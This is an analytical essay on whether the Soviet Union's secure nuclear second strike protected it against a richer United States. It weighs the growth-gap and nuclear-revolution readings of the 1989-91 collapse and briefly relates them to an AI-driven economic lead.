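# The Soviet collapse and the limits of nuclear security against a richer rival

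## What a secure second strike protects, and how the Soviet Union ended

The Soviet Union was a federation of fifteen republics that the Communist Party governed from Moscow. It was the main military rival of the United States for four decades after the Second World War, and it ceased to exist in December 1991 without having been invaded. In September 1990, it had 10,271 long-range nuclear warheads and the United States had 10,563, according to treaty figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. Both true totals were higher because the treaty's rules counted bombers as carrying fewer warheads than they did, according to a note in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* (1998).

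The Soviet Union's nuclear arsenal could have devastated any attacker. But while competing with a much richer country, the Soviet Union lost its allies, its standing as a superpower and finally its existence. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the gap in wealth contributed. If it contributed a great deal, nuclear weapons protect their owners less than the owners tend to suppose, and a country that pulled far ahead through artificial intelligence (AI) might bring down a nuclear-armed rival without firing at it.

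### What makes a second strike secure

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave the usual definition in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with damage the attacker would find unacceptable. When two countries both have this ability, a first strike by either is suicidal.

Counting warheads does not show whether a country has a secure second strike, because only the weapons that would survive an attack can deter one. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) rebutted a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He assumed that the bombers were spread over ten sites, each in a shelter that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, and still estimated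 a bomber's chance of surviving the attack on it at about one in a million.

Survival was also only one of six hurdles Wohlstetter listed for a second-strike force. The force has to run in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms, and then survive the attack. Somebody has to decide to retaliate and get the order to the crews. The bombers or missiles then need enough range to reach their targets, a way past the enemy's defences, and enough power to destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

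Wohlstetter feared that the United States might fail this test at some point in the 1960s. But the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press judge that a disarming strike had stopped being realistic for either superpower by the middle of that decade. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they write that planners guarded against such a strike by hardening their weapons, hiding them, and having plenty of them in different forms.

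A hardened silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground that holds a missile, and an attacker has to land a warhead very close to destroy it. Lieber and Press estimate that in 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo. At that rate, firing one such warhead at each of 200 silos would have left about 180 intact.

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar. A searcher has to rely mostly on sound, across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and the boats are designed to be quiet. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, pointed out in the same 80,000 Hours interview that one boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who finds all but one boat has probably still failed. In 1990 Soviet submarines had 940 missiles with 2,804 warheads, though the US Navy had been good at tracking those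 submarines for parts of the Cold War.

Mobile launchers on land, like submarines at sea, protect missiles by making them hard to find, but they do this less well because satellites can see them. Pavel Podvig (2021), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, translated a Soviet staff note from about 1990 that describes how the Soviet mobile missiles operated. The Soviet Union then had 243 single-warhead missiles on trucks and 24 ten-warhead missiles on trains. A full division of 36 trucks had a patrol area about the size of Denmark, and a division of four trains had up to 10,000 kilometres of track. About a fifth of the regiments were away from their bases at any time, and all would leave in a crisis.

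The planners expected these missiles to survive a full American attack and then hit up to 80 targets in the United States. Podvig guesses that the figure is based on one surviving train and about 50 surviving trucks. The train would carry three missiles with ten warheads each, and each truck would carry one missile with a single warhead, for a total of about 80 warheads. The drafters wanted to reach 200 targets. Podvig calls that number arbitrary and sees no way it would deter better than 80.

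CIA analysts judged in *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Late 1990s* (1988) that Soviet leaders apparently believed either side could devastate the other after absorbing an attack, and thought it highly unlikely that either could achieve decisive superiority. How much those leaders trusted their own force is disputed.

Deterrence works against an adversary who is considering an act, such as invasion or nuclear attack, and can be frightened out of it. Winter-Levy extends this to coercion, arguing that anyone who presses a nuclear-armed state over its territory or the survival of its regime risks nuclear escalation, which limits what even a much richer rival can demand. It is much harder to say how nuclear weapons could help a state keep an ally whose people want to leave, or one of its own republics that wants to secede.

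### From parity to dissolution

For most of the 1960s American analysts argued about whether Moscow was aiming for nuclear supremacy. The board responsible for the official estimates doubted that Moscow could realistically hope for a decisive lead, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had reached rough equality. By a CIA estimate, its economy also peaked relative to that of the United States in 1970, at 57 per cent of American output. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) reports that economists have criticised this estimate as far too generous.

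Deudney and Ikenberry (2011) call the end of the Cold War a "cluster of events" in *The end of the Cold War after 20 years*, although people often tell it as a single story. They note that scholars disagree about the causes and about which of the events most needs explaining. To understand what nuclear weapons protect, it is important to distinguish between the end of the rivalry with the United States, the loss of Eastern Europe, and the break-up of the Soviet state. These events overlapped in time, but different people brought them about.

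The rivalry had eased in the 1970s and then revived. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and President Jimmy Carter withdrew an arms treaty from the Senate and banned grain sales in response. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1981–1991* puts the low point in the autumn of 1983, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, NATO deployed new missiles in Western Europe and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks. Mikhail Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985. In December 1987 he and President Ronald Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. A year later he promised the United Nations to cut Soviet ground forces by 500,000, with no matching American cut, and by February 1989 Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. After he met President George H.W. Bush at Malta that December, Gorbachev's spokesman announced, "We buried the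 Cold War at the bottom of the Mediterranean Sea." The Soviet Union still existed in July 1991, when the two leaders signed START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

Communist rule collapsed faster in Eastern Europe. The CIA's *At Cold War's End*, a history with declassified documents, recounts that in 1989 the opposition movement Solidarity won an election in Poland and formed a government, Germans opened the Berlin Wall in November, the Czechoslovak regime fell in about ten days, and Romanians executed their dictator on Christmas Day. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Sergei Tarasenko, an aide to the foreign minister, later said that force might have set off a violent collapse and would not have saved the empire. By April 1990 American intelligence considered the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, "essentially dead" militarily.

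At the White House on 31 May 1990, Bush asked Gorbachev whether the Germans had a right to choose their own alliance. Gorbachev agreed that they did, which infuriated his delegation. In July he dropped his remaining conditions. East Germany, the main Soviet gain from the Second World War, became part of a NATO member.

The Soviet Union began to break up from within. Estonia declared sovereignty within the Union in November 1988, and Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. Gorbachev spent the first half of 1991 negotiating a looser union, with a treaty due to be signed on 20 August. Hardliners detained him just before that date and tried to take power, but their coup collapsed in three days. Real authority passed to Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and to the leaders of the other republics. Infoplease's *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* dates Yeltsin's ban on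 the Communist Party to 23 August and Ukraine's declaration of independence to the next day. Ukrainian voters confirmed independence on 1 December. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus met at a hunting lodge and agreed to dissolve the Union. Bush heard the news before Gorbachev did. On 25 December Gorbachev resigned and, according to Lumen Learning's *Dissolution of the USSR*, handed Yeltsin control of the nuclear launch codes along with his other powers.

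The arsenal played very little part in these events. If anything, the disorder was starting to damage it. The staff note that Podvig translated records a proposal to halve the patrols of mobile missiles, partly for fear of sabotage. More than 3,000 strategic weapons were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In September 1991 the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the weapons during the coup. Gorbachev said "Absolutely", but Nunn was not convinced.

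That exchange comes from documents published by the National Security Archive (2021), a research group in Washington. The same documents make it hard to argue that the United States broke up the Soviet Union on purpose. Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, wanted to keep it together because they feared what one official called "Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons". In Madrid in October 1991, Bush told Gorbachev, "we support the center and you personally." But Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, argued that a voluntary break-up was in the American interest, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw some benefit in dividing control of the arsenal among several republics, because that might reduce the size of any attack. Bush's policy was still to support the central government, which collapsed anyway.

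### Which losses the Soviet Union suffered

"The Soviet Union lost" can mean several things, and writers disagree about nuclear weapons mostly because they mean different things by it.

| Loss | What it means | Did the Soviet Union suffer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | A foreign army takes the country | No |
| Coercion over vital interests | A rival's threats force a concession on territory or survival | No, with German unification as the doubtful case |
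| Loss of allies | Allied states leave or change sides | Yes, 1989–1991 |
| Loss of great-power status | Other governments stop treating the country as a peer of the strongest | Yes, 1990–1991 |
| Fall of the regime | The ruling party or group loses power | Yes, August 1991 |
| Break-up of the state | The country divides into several | Yes, December 1991 |

The order runs from losses an enemy inflicts by force to losses that can happen without any enemy action. They are not ranked by size, since break-up is about as complete a loss as conquest, at least for the state concerned.

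Germany is a doubtful case because Gorbachev gave up something most of his colleagues thought vital, and did so under pressure, though the pressure came from need rather than a threat of attack. In December 1988 American analysts wrote that his need for calm abroad gave the West considerable leverage, but they expected that leverage not to extend to the Soviet system itself or to Soviet superpower status. That was a reasonable guess, but both were gone within three years.

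The loss of superpower status is the hardest to put a date on, but the status was mostly lost by early 1990, because by then it depended on American recognition. Tarasenko recalled that Gorbachev and his foreign minister felt at the time that it "would go up in smoke unless it was reaffirmed by the Americans". The CIA history adds that Washington kept recognising it, more from worry about Soviet weakness than from respect for Soviet strength.

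So the Soviet Union escaped the two losses that a nuclear threat is best suited to prevent and suffered the other four. That pattern fits the claim that the arsenal prevented those two losses, and fits equally well the claim that preventing them was not enough to save the country.

### The argument in steps

Someone who takes the Soviet case as a warning about nuclear security would argue roughly like this:

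1. The Soviet arsenal was secure: it could have retaliated after any attack.
2. The Soviet Union lost anyway: its allies, its status, its regime and its existence as a state.
3. It lost because its rival was economically superior.
4. So a secure arsenal does not protect a state against an economically superior rival.
5. So a much faster lead, driven by AI, could do the same to a nuclear-armed state sooner.

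Step 2 is historical fact, and step 1 is close to it if "secure" refers to the hardware. Step 3 is a causal claim about an event that happened once, so it is hard to test. Step 4 generalises from that single case, and its meaning depends on whether "protect" means protection from conquest or from everything in the table. Step 5 holds only if the same mechanism applies to a new technology and works faster there.

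Lalwani and Winter-Levy argue that, as long as nuclear deterrence lasts, the advantages of AI will not necessarily let one state completely dominate another. Even if they are right, step 5 could still be true, because the Soviet Union broke up without another state dominating it.

Four readings of the Soviet collapse bear on this chain at different points:

- The view that the Soviet Union lost to a growth gap disputes none of the steps, and supplies the evidence for step 3, that American economic superiority decided the outcome.
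- The view that the arsenal worked and made retreat safe disputes step 4: the weapons did protect the country from its rival, and so its leaders could afford to give up positions abroad.
- The view that domestic reform and nationalism ended the Soviet state disputes step 3: the causes of the break-up were at home.
- The view that Soviet leaders distrusted their deterrent and overspent disputes step 1: an arsenal that its owners do not believe in fails to give them security, whatever it could have done in a war.

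## The view that the Soviet Union lost to a growth gap its arsenal could not close

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth made a detailed case that economic decline drove Moscow out of the Cold War. They explain why Soviet leaders in the late 1980s cut foreign commitments and military costs to fit their reduced means while opening the economy to the West. They state that they are not explaining the collapse of the Soviet Union itself. If they are right, the gap in wealth accounts for the loss of allies and of superpower status, but explaining the end of the Soviet state in December 1991 would require a further argument.

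They also count only one kind of pressure, the economic cost of carrying on as before. They hardly mention nuclear weapons, except to remark that the arsenal gave a margin of safety that made retreat easier to accept.

### How the gap opened

The Soviet economy grew quickly from the 1920s to the 1960s, except during the war years. Growth slowed steadily from 1960, and the slowdown suddenly worsened in the mid-1970s. Brooks and Wohlforth calculate that growth rates fell by half between 1975 and 1980.

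Western economists had worked out the underlying problem by the late 1960s. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, retraces the reasoning of Abram Bergson, the leading American specialist. It starts from a standard way of dividing up growth:

growth of output ≈ growth of productivity + a × growth of capital + (1 − a) × growth of labour

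Here a is the weight of capital in production, a number between 0 and 1. Soviet planners could make capital grow faster by ordering more investment. But the workforce was growing slowly, so unless productivity improved, capital had to grow faster than output. For illustration, if a is 0.4, the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year and productivity does not grow, then output growth of 5 per cent requires capital to grow by 11 per cent. Capital can keep growing faster than output only if investment takes a growing share of output, which leaves less for consumers or the army. The Soviet investment share rose from about 23 per cent of output in the late 1950s to about 27 per cent by 1969, but growth still slowed.

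The Soviet Union could close the gap only by raising productivity, which had nearly stopped growing. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, whose estimates Trachtenberg reproduces, estimated that productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year in the 1950s, 0.8 per cent in the 1960s and 0.1 per cent in the 1970s, then shrank by 0.2 per cent a year from 1980 to 1987. They also found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education.

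A planned economy also suffered more from a slowdown than a market economy would have. Soviet factories made poor goods and users maintained them badly, so much of each year's output only replaced things that had broken. Brooks and Wohlforth report that most economists suspect a Soviet-type economy growing at 3 per cent was effectively stagnant.

In the decade before Gorbachev took office in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Over ten years, a gap of that size would take a country from the Soviet peak of 57 per cent of its rival's output to about 52 per cent. Brooks and Wohlforth compare this with Britain before the First World War. From 1893 to 1913 the British economy grew by 56 per cent and the German economy by 90 per cent, a difference they put at 0.8 points a year, though those totals imply about one. The gap badly alarmed British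 politicians and industrialists, and Britain responded by cutting commitments and seeking better relations with its rivals.

Still, a loss of five points is a gentle decline, and a CIA estimate from 1984 shows an even gentler one, from 58 per cent of American output in 1975 to 55 per cent. The agency also estimated that the United States and its allies produced three times as much as the Warsaw Pact countries in 1960, and that the ratio was about the same in 1970 and 1980. But the Communist Party had declared in its 1961 programme that the Soviet Union would overtake American output per person by the end of the decade, and by the early 1980s Soviet leaders could see that they would never catch up without a dramatic turnaround.

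### How good the figures are

Economists have disputed all these numbers. Analysts now agree that the official Soviet statistics overstated output, and the CIA reworked those statistics in complicated ways to produce its own estimates. The Russian economist G. I. Khanin produced a third, more pessimistic set that removes many of the accounting contradictions in the other two, but economists disagree about his method.

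All three sets of figures show that growth slowed after 1960. The official Soviet figures show a sharper slowdown than the CIA's, so a Soviet planner who trusted them and projected the trend forward had more reason to worry than someone in Washington using the CIA's. Depending on the series, the economy in 1985 was either stuck in slow growth or about to start shrinking.

The level of Soviet output is much less certain. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of making the Soviet economy look about three times its real size and wanted to abolish the agency. Trachtenberg thinks the CIA's figures were probably too high, but by much less, because an economy as small as Moynihan claimed could never have built the Soviet armed forces. Angus Maddison, an authority on national accounts, wrote in 1998 that the agency's growth estimates were "the best documented and most reasonable estimates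 we have". The debate was still going in 2018, when *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* compared Trachtenberg's assessment with one by Andrew Marshall and Abram Shulsky.

It is unclear which side of this dispute helps the growth-gap view. If Moynihan was right, a much smaller economy was supporting the same army, so the strain was worse than people thought. But it would also mean the Soviet Union had kept up for decades with a rival several times richer, which makes it harder to say that a gap in wealth was bound to bring it down.

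### Why decline pressed harder on Moscow than on Britain

Britain declined for generations but, unlike the Soviet Union, did not lose its main allies in a single year. Brooks and Wohlforth give four reasons why Soviet leaders were more sensitive to decline than the leaders of earlier great powers.

The Soviet Union had only one rival superpower, so any decline relative to the United States was plainly a loss for Moscow. The world's other large advanced economies were American allies. Britain, by contrast, had been losing ground to several countries at once and could hope that they would use up their new strength against one another.

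The Soviet Union was also the challenger. A leading state can lose ground for years and still lead, as the United States did for about fifteen years after 1945 while other countries recovered from the war. A challenger that has never come close to the leader's output, and has stopped gaining, will eventually have to find another role. Brooks and Wohlforth add that this change is painful for an elite that has defined itself by opposing the existing order.

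The empire was also costly. Brooks and Wohlforth put the Soviet defence burden in the early 1980s at 15 to 20 per cent of output and roughly 40 per cent of the state budget. The 15 per cent figure is the CIA's estimate for 1980. The economist Clifford Gaddy derived the 20 per cent figure from the defence sector's share of the workforce, and Gorbachev used it too. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for defence industry and an opponent of cuts, put the burden at less than 12 per cent in the late 1980s, but later conceded that it might have been 15.

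CIA analysts had earlier estimated the burden in the 1960s at about 9 per cent. The apparent near-doubling since then is probably mostly a change in measurement. *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (Trachtenberg, 2014) cites later CIA calculations in which military spending grew by 2.5 per cent a year in the 1970s and the whole economy by 2.7 per cent. How far this spending caused the slowdown is disputed, but the growth-gap view requires only that the spending was very large and that a slow economy made it harder to bear.

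The Eastern European allies cost money as well. Moscow sent them energy and raw materials in exchange for manufactured goods, mostly worse than those it could have bought on the world market. By the 1980s it had used up the deposits that were easiest to exploit, so its exports cost more to extract, while the goods it received were falling further behind world standards. It also paid for large subsidised loans to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria after the Polish crisis of 1980–81. In 1984 a summit of the bloc's trade organisation, the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, told the allies in its final document to start "supplying the USSR with the products it needs".

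Buying from the West instead was expensive. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Soviet bloc, notes that Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet Union, which pushed up the prices it paid. In the 1980s West German machine tools cost Soviet buyers about 58 per cent more than they cost Western buyers.

The last of the four reasons is technology. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers and American factories made 8,668,000, or about 170 for each Soviet one. The gap worried the Soviet armed forces because the same microelectronics were going into weapons and military communications. Many Soviet policymakers thought their existing conventional weapons were competitive, but they feared the generation the Americans were developing. General M. A. Gareev, a former deputy chief of staff, later described a plan for a crash programme in microelectronics modelled on the old one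 for nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union had built its missiles and thermonuclear bombs in the 1950s, when its economy was doing better against its rivals than it ever did again, and by the 1980s it had much less to spare.

### Cut off from global production

Soviet technology had long lagged, and the traditional Russian response was to hold down consumption and put the savings into catching up. So a technology lag alone does not explain why Soviet leaders turned to the outside world in the 1980s. In the most original part of their argument, Brooks and Wohlforth attribute this turn to a change in how rich countries produced things.

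New technology had become so expensive and risky to develop that even large multinational firms began to share the work. In information technology and biotechnology, one study counted an average of 6.5 new alliances a year in 1970–75 and 271 a year in 1984–87. By many estimates, more than 90 per cent of the alliances formed in the 1980s were within Western Europe, Japan and North America. Better transport and communications also let firms put each stage of production wherever it worked best. American offshore outsourcing grew from $48.8 billion in 1972 to $356 billion in 1987.

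The Soviet Union had no part in this cooperation between firms across borders. An American computer firm could split the cost of a new chip with a Japanese partner and have the parts made in a third country. Its Soviet counterpart had to develop nearly everything at home and get its components from inside the bloc. Firms cooperated across borders most in industries such as microelectronics, aerospace, telecommunications and new materials, which modern armies also depend on. Isolation therefore hurt Soviet arms makers as well as the rest of Soviet industry.

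Stealing and buying foreign technology could not close the growth gap. The economist Joseph Berliner pointed out in 1973 that technical knowledge crosses borders through publications, products and people. People transfer it best and publications worst, but the Soviet Union relied most on publications and least on people. Vladimir Putin, a KGB officer in the 1980s, later recalled that agents in industrial espionage grew frustrated because the Soviet economy could not use what they stole.

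Foreign investment and joint ventures would have brought in people from abroad. In 1987 the Soviet government legalised foreign direct investment for the first time since the 1920s, and in December 1988 it let foreigners own a majority of a joint venture. But Western governments would not relax their export controls for an adversary, so economic opening depended on a change in foreign policy. At the Washington summit in December 1987, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, told the American secretary of state that the Soviet Union was accepting a lopsided missile treaty because "we cannot continue to be isolated."

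This link between trade and retreat is plausible but less certain than the rest of the argument. Soviet leaders made large unilateral cuts without any firm promise of Western technology in return. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that retreat still made sense because isolation was making the arms race harder to afford. They admit that the evidence about Gorbachev's own motives is incomplete.

### What Soviet leaders saw

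Decline can change policy only if leaders notice it. On 4 October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that they must aim to prevent another round of the arms race. If the country were drawn into one, he said, "we will lose it, because we are already at the limit of our capabilities." He also thought Japan and West Germany might soon add their strength to America's.

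The speech is not strong evidence by itself, because a leader arguing for concessions has a motive to make the alternative sound terrible. But according to the record of that session, Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov and Yegor Ligachev, both more conservative than Gorbachev, also argued for greater concessions on intermediate-range missiles.

Brooks and Wohlforth's strongest evidence comes from Soviet officials who hated the outcome. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, joined the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. Asked in 1999 whether the Soviet Union had needed to get out of the Cold War, he answered "Absolutely", and said it had lacked the power to oppose the whole of NATO. Akhromeev, who hanged himself when the coup failed, had written with a fellow traditionalist that the country had run out of economic means for military confrontation. Igor Belousov, who headed the commission in charge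 of arms production, was ready to accept a two-to-one disadvantage or worse in the START treaty because the economy was nearly broken.

Men like these wanted to blame Gorbachev for the collapse, so it would have suited them to say that the country could have carried on. Most of them said it could not have. But most of this testimony dates from after the events, and scholars still disagree about how widely the armed forces shared the view. English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that Brooks and Wohlforth favour material causes at the expense of the reformers' ideas.

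Soviet leaders were reluctant to pay for the empire even before Gorbachev. Since 1968 Moscow had claimed the right to use force wherever communist rule was in danger, a policy known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. By 1981 Solidarity was threatening communist rule in Poland. At a Politburo meeting on 10 December that year, the KGB head, Yuri Andropov, said Soviet troops would not go in, "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". He warned that the West would respond with heavy economic and political sanctions, and said Soviet leaders had to be "concerned above all with our own country". The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the chief ideologist, Mikhail Suslov, also ruled out sending troops.

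Three days later the Polish government imposed martial law, so nobody found out whether the Politburo would have kept to this. Kramer, who brought much of the evidence to English-speaking readers, considered Andropov's remark about Solidarity an anomaly. Trachtenberg thinks Andropov only said aloud what his colleagues had already decided. He points out that they would not promise to support the Polish leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, even when it became clear that he might not act without such a promise. Trachtenberg's reading is more convincing, since Politburo members had little reason to bluff one another in a secret meeting.

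### Why the change came when it did

The Polish decision supports the growth-gap view but also raises a difficulty for it. If Soviet leaders already knew in 1981 that they could not afford to invade Poland, it is strange that the great retreat did not begin until 1988.

Kramer pressed this objection in 1999. Politburo transcripts from 1980 onwards are full of anxious remarks about Soviet relative power, yet in his view Brezhnev, Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko would never have considered Gorbachev's liberalising steps. If leaders who saw the same decline acted so differently, something besides decline must explain the difference. Kramer's main candidate is ideology. He notes that by the 1970s the centrally planned economies clearly could not keep pace with the West. A state that cared only about power would have copied its rival's methods, but fundamental reform of the bloc's trade organisation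 was not on the agenda until the end of the 1980s.

Wohlforth (2000), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, replied that leaders first try the remedies that least disturb what they believe. Gorbachev at first planned higher military spending for 1986–90, escalated the war in Afghanistan, and tried to speed up the economy with the help of the defence industries. He turned to deep cuts only after this had failed. Each year of stagnation also added evidence that the slump was not temporary, so decline was a much worse problem in 1988 than in 1980. Gorbachev's predecessors had also acted, capping the growth of military spending and ruling out sending troops to Poland.

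Wohlforth argues that a declining power can lash out, hold fast, or appease and retrench. He claims that retrenchment was likely, though not inevitable, for a country clearly weaker than its rival, especially in a world with nuclear weapons.

The reply deals fairly well with the gap between 1981 and 1988, but it has two weaknesses. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that nobody has settled how long a delay between decline and response would count against their theory, and without a limit almost any delay can be made to fit. More seriously, Gorbachev caused part of the pressure he was under. The budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988 and 11 per cent in 1989. Brooks and Wohlforth blame his failed attempt at acceleration for the deficit, hidden inflation and rising debt. A more cautious leader might have faced years of stagnation without a fiscal crisis. Moscow's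 shortage of money in 1989–91, when it accepted defeat on Western terms, is therefore a poor measure of how much damage the gap with the United States had done.

Trachtenberg disputes the timing from the other direction, arguing that Wohlforth did not take his own theory far enough. He reads Brooks and Wohlforth's charts as showing that the slowdown started in the late 1960s and that American growth overtook Soviet growth around 1974. Soviet leaders knew about the economic problems early. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin described most of the system's defects in a speech in 1965, and Brezhnev took them up with the Central Committee in 1972. One figure in Soviet industry remarked afterwards that "the speeches get nicer and nicer, while things get worse and worse."

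If economic weakness makes a state cautious, Soviet caution should have begun in the 1960s, and Trachtenberg thinks it did. In 1972 Brezhnev refused to cancel President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow over the American bombing of Hanoi. In 1973 he hinted to the leader of the Italian Communists that they should stay out of government, because their entry would alarm the West. He also refused to fight for the Arab states in that year's war with Israel. Henry Kissinger, who was trying to push Soviet influence out of the Middle East, admitted privately in 1974 that the Soviets were "getting nothing out of détente".

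The awkward cases are Angola, Afghanistan and the Soviet military build-up. Trachtenberg argues that Moscow went into Angola in 1975 without a strategic plan and invaded Afghanistan reluctantly because it was afraid of losing the country. He says the Soviet Union outspent the United States in the 1970s mainly because American military spending fell as the Vietnam War ended, but he accepts that the purpose of the Soviet programmes is still an open question.

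Trachtenberg makes a good case that the Soviet Union was warier under Brezhnev than most people thought at the time. But its economic weakness lasted from the mid-1960s to 1991, so that weakness cannot by itself explain why Soviet troops went into Kabul in 1979 but stayed in their barracks in 1989. Caution was also not the obvious result of decline, since most Western analysts who took the economic trouble seriously expected it to make Moscow more aggressive.

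Trachtenberg also asks why a nuclear power could not have held its own with a weak economy. If the United States had no way to disarm the Soviet Union, the value of American superiority in other weapons is unclear. Much of the technology that alarmed Soviet officers was conventional, and in October 1986 Gorbachev expected to lose an arms race. Brooks and Wohlforth do not settle this, because they measure the cost of the whole Soviet position, which included an alliance system, clients abroad and a claim to equality with the United States. Deterring an attack might have cost much less. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that any proper explanation of the Soviet collapse must center on the nuclear revolution, the idea that military superiority loses most of its meaning once both sides can retaliate.

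## The view that the arsenal worked and made retreat safe

Trachtenberg asks why a nuclear power could not hold its own with a weak economy. In the work of the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis, leading exponents of the nuclear revolution thesis, the answer is that it could, as far as attack is concerned. On this view the Soviet arsenal worked. Nobody invaded the country, and its leaders could safely give up positions abroad that a more exposed state might have fought to keep.

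### Why wealth buys less security

With conventional forces, a country's security depends on the size of its army relative to its neighbour's. If the neighbour doubles its army and the country's own stays the same, the country becomes less safe, and a richer neighbour can keep doubling.

Stephen Walt, in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, credits Waltz, Jervis and several others with working out how nuclear weapons change what a state needs to do to be secure. It only has to be able to inflict more damage than conquering it would be worth, rather than stop an invader at the border. Jervis stressed that the danger is mutual, so a country could win every battle and still lose its cities.

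Retaliation depends on how many warheads survive an attack and reach their targets. A rival with ten times as many weapons gains little unless the extra ones push that number close to zero. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz therefore defined nuclear parity as the point at which both countries have second-strike forces, whatever the forces' size or quality.

Simple arithmetic shows why destroying a whole arsenal is so hard. If an attacker has a probability p of destroying each weapon, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all n weapons is pⁿ. In 2000, Waltz gave the example of China, which had five to seven missiles that could hit almost any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. They were vulnerable because they ran on liquid fuel and could not move. But an attacker with a 95 per cent chance against each of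 18 such missiles would have only about a 40 per cent chance of destroying them all. Waltz doubted that the United States would stake Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego on having found and destroyed every one. Against 1,000 weapons, even with a 99 per cent chance against each, the odds of destroying them all are about one in 23,000.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption of independence. An attacker who cuts the link between the leadership and the missile crews, or who finds one method of tracking every submarine, could disable many weapons at once, and money helps with both. Lieber, Press and another political scientist, Brendan Green, have challenged the thesis on similar grounds.

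Waltz thought even a small nuclear force could easily be made to survive an attack. Trachtenberg, a critic, quotes him in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* as writing that even "weak and poor states" can build such forces, because bombs are easy to hide and move. Wohlstetter's ten-bomber calculation suggests that a small force in known places is highly vulnerable. But the Soviet case does not depend on who was right. Waltz believed a minimal deterrent worked as well as a maximal one, so the 80 targets that Soviet planners counted on hitting would have been more than enough for him.

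If the arsenal worked, the Soviet Union lost very little security against attack by falling further behind American output in the decade before 1985. Waltz, in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, held that nuclear weapons offer security at a reasonable price. That is hard to reconcile with Soviet defence spending of 15 to 20 per cent of output, unless Moscow was paying for a great deal besides deterrence.

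### The limits of the claim

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *New Nuclear Age Beyond Deterrence* makes the modest core claim that states with survivable nuclear weapons are unlikely to be conquered, because no adversary would risk annihilation to take their territory, or even to threaten to take it. Including threats extends the claim from conquest to coercion over vital interests.

Waltz sometimes made a stronger claim. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* he wrote that only nuclear weapons can dissuade the United States "from working its will on other nations". Taken literally, this is false for 1989–91, because Washington got most of what it wanted from a state with thousands of warheads. But Waltz was discussing the invasion of Iraq and what other governments would learn from it. If "working its will" means using force, the Soviet case does not contradict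 him.

"Vital interests" is so loosely defined that anyone defending the thesis can conclude that whatever a nuclear state gave up was not vital, and then no concession would ever count as evidence against the thesis. The only way to prevent this is to ask what the state's own leaders called vital before they gave way, which is why the records on Germany matter.

On this view, nuclear weapons were never expected to keep a state's allies. Defense Priorities (2025), an American think tank that favours fewer commitments abroad, argues that nuclear deterrence becomes less credible when a state extends it to allies whose fate is not vital to it. Waltz noted that West Europeans began to doubt in the 1950s whether the United States would risk its own cities for them. Moreover, the push to take Poland and East Germany out of the Soviet bloc in 1989 came from their own people.

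The thesis also does not address economic growth or whether citizens accept their government. Waltz claimed that nuclear weapons change how states get security but leave them competing in a world with no authority above them. He kept to this narrow standard after the Soviet collapse. In a 1993 article, reprinted as *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (2008), he held that a two-power world survived in altered form, partly because "Russia still takes care of itself". As Budjeryn (2026) points out in *Structure amid change*, Russia did keep nuclear parity with the United States and the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council. These are odd grounds for judging the survival of a state that had just lost fourteen of its fifteen republics, and by 2000 Waltz was writing that the world had become unipolar when the Soviet Union fell.

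### Why safety might lead to retreat

Deudney and Ikenberry used the thesis to explain Soviet behaviour in their winter 1991/92 article *The International Sources of Soviet Change*. They restated this explanation in *Pushing and pulling* (2011).

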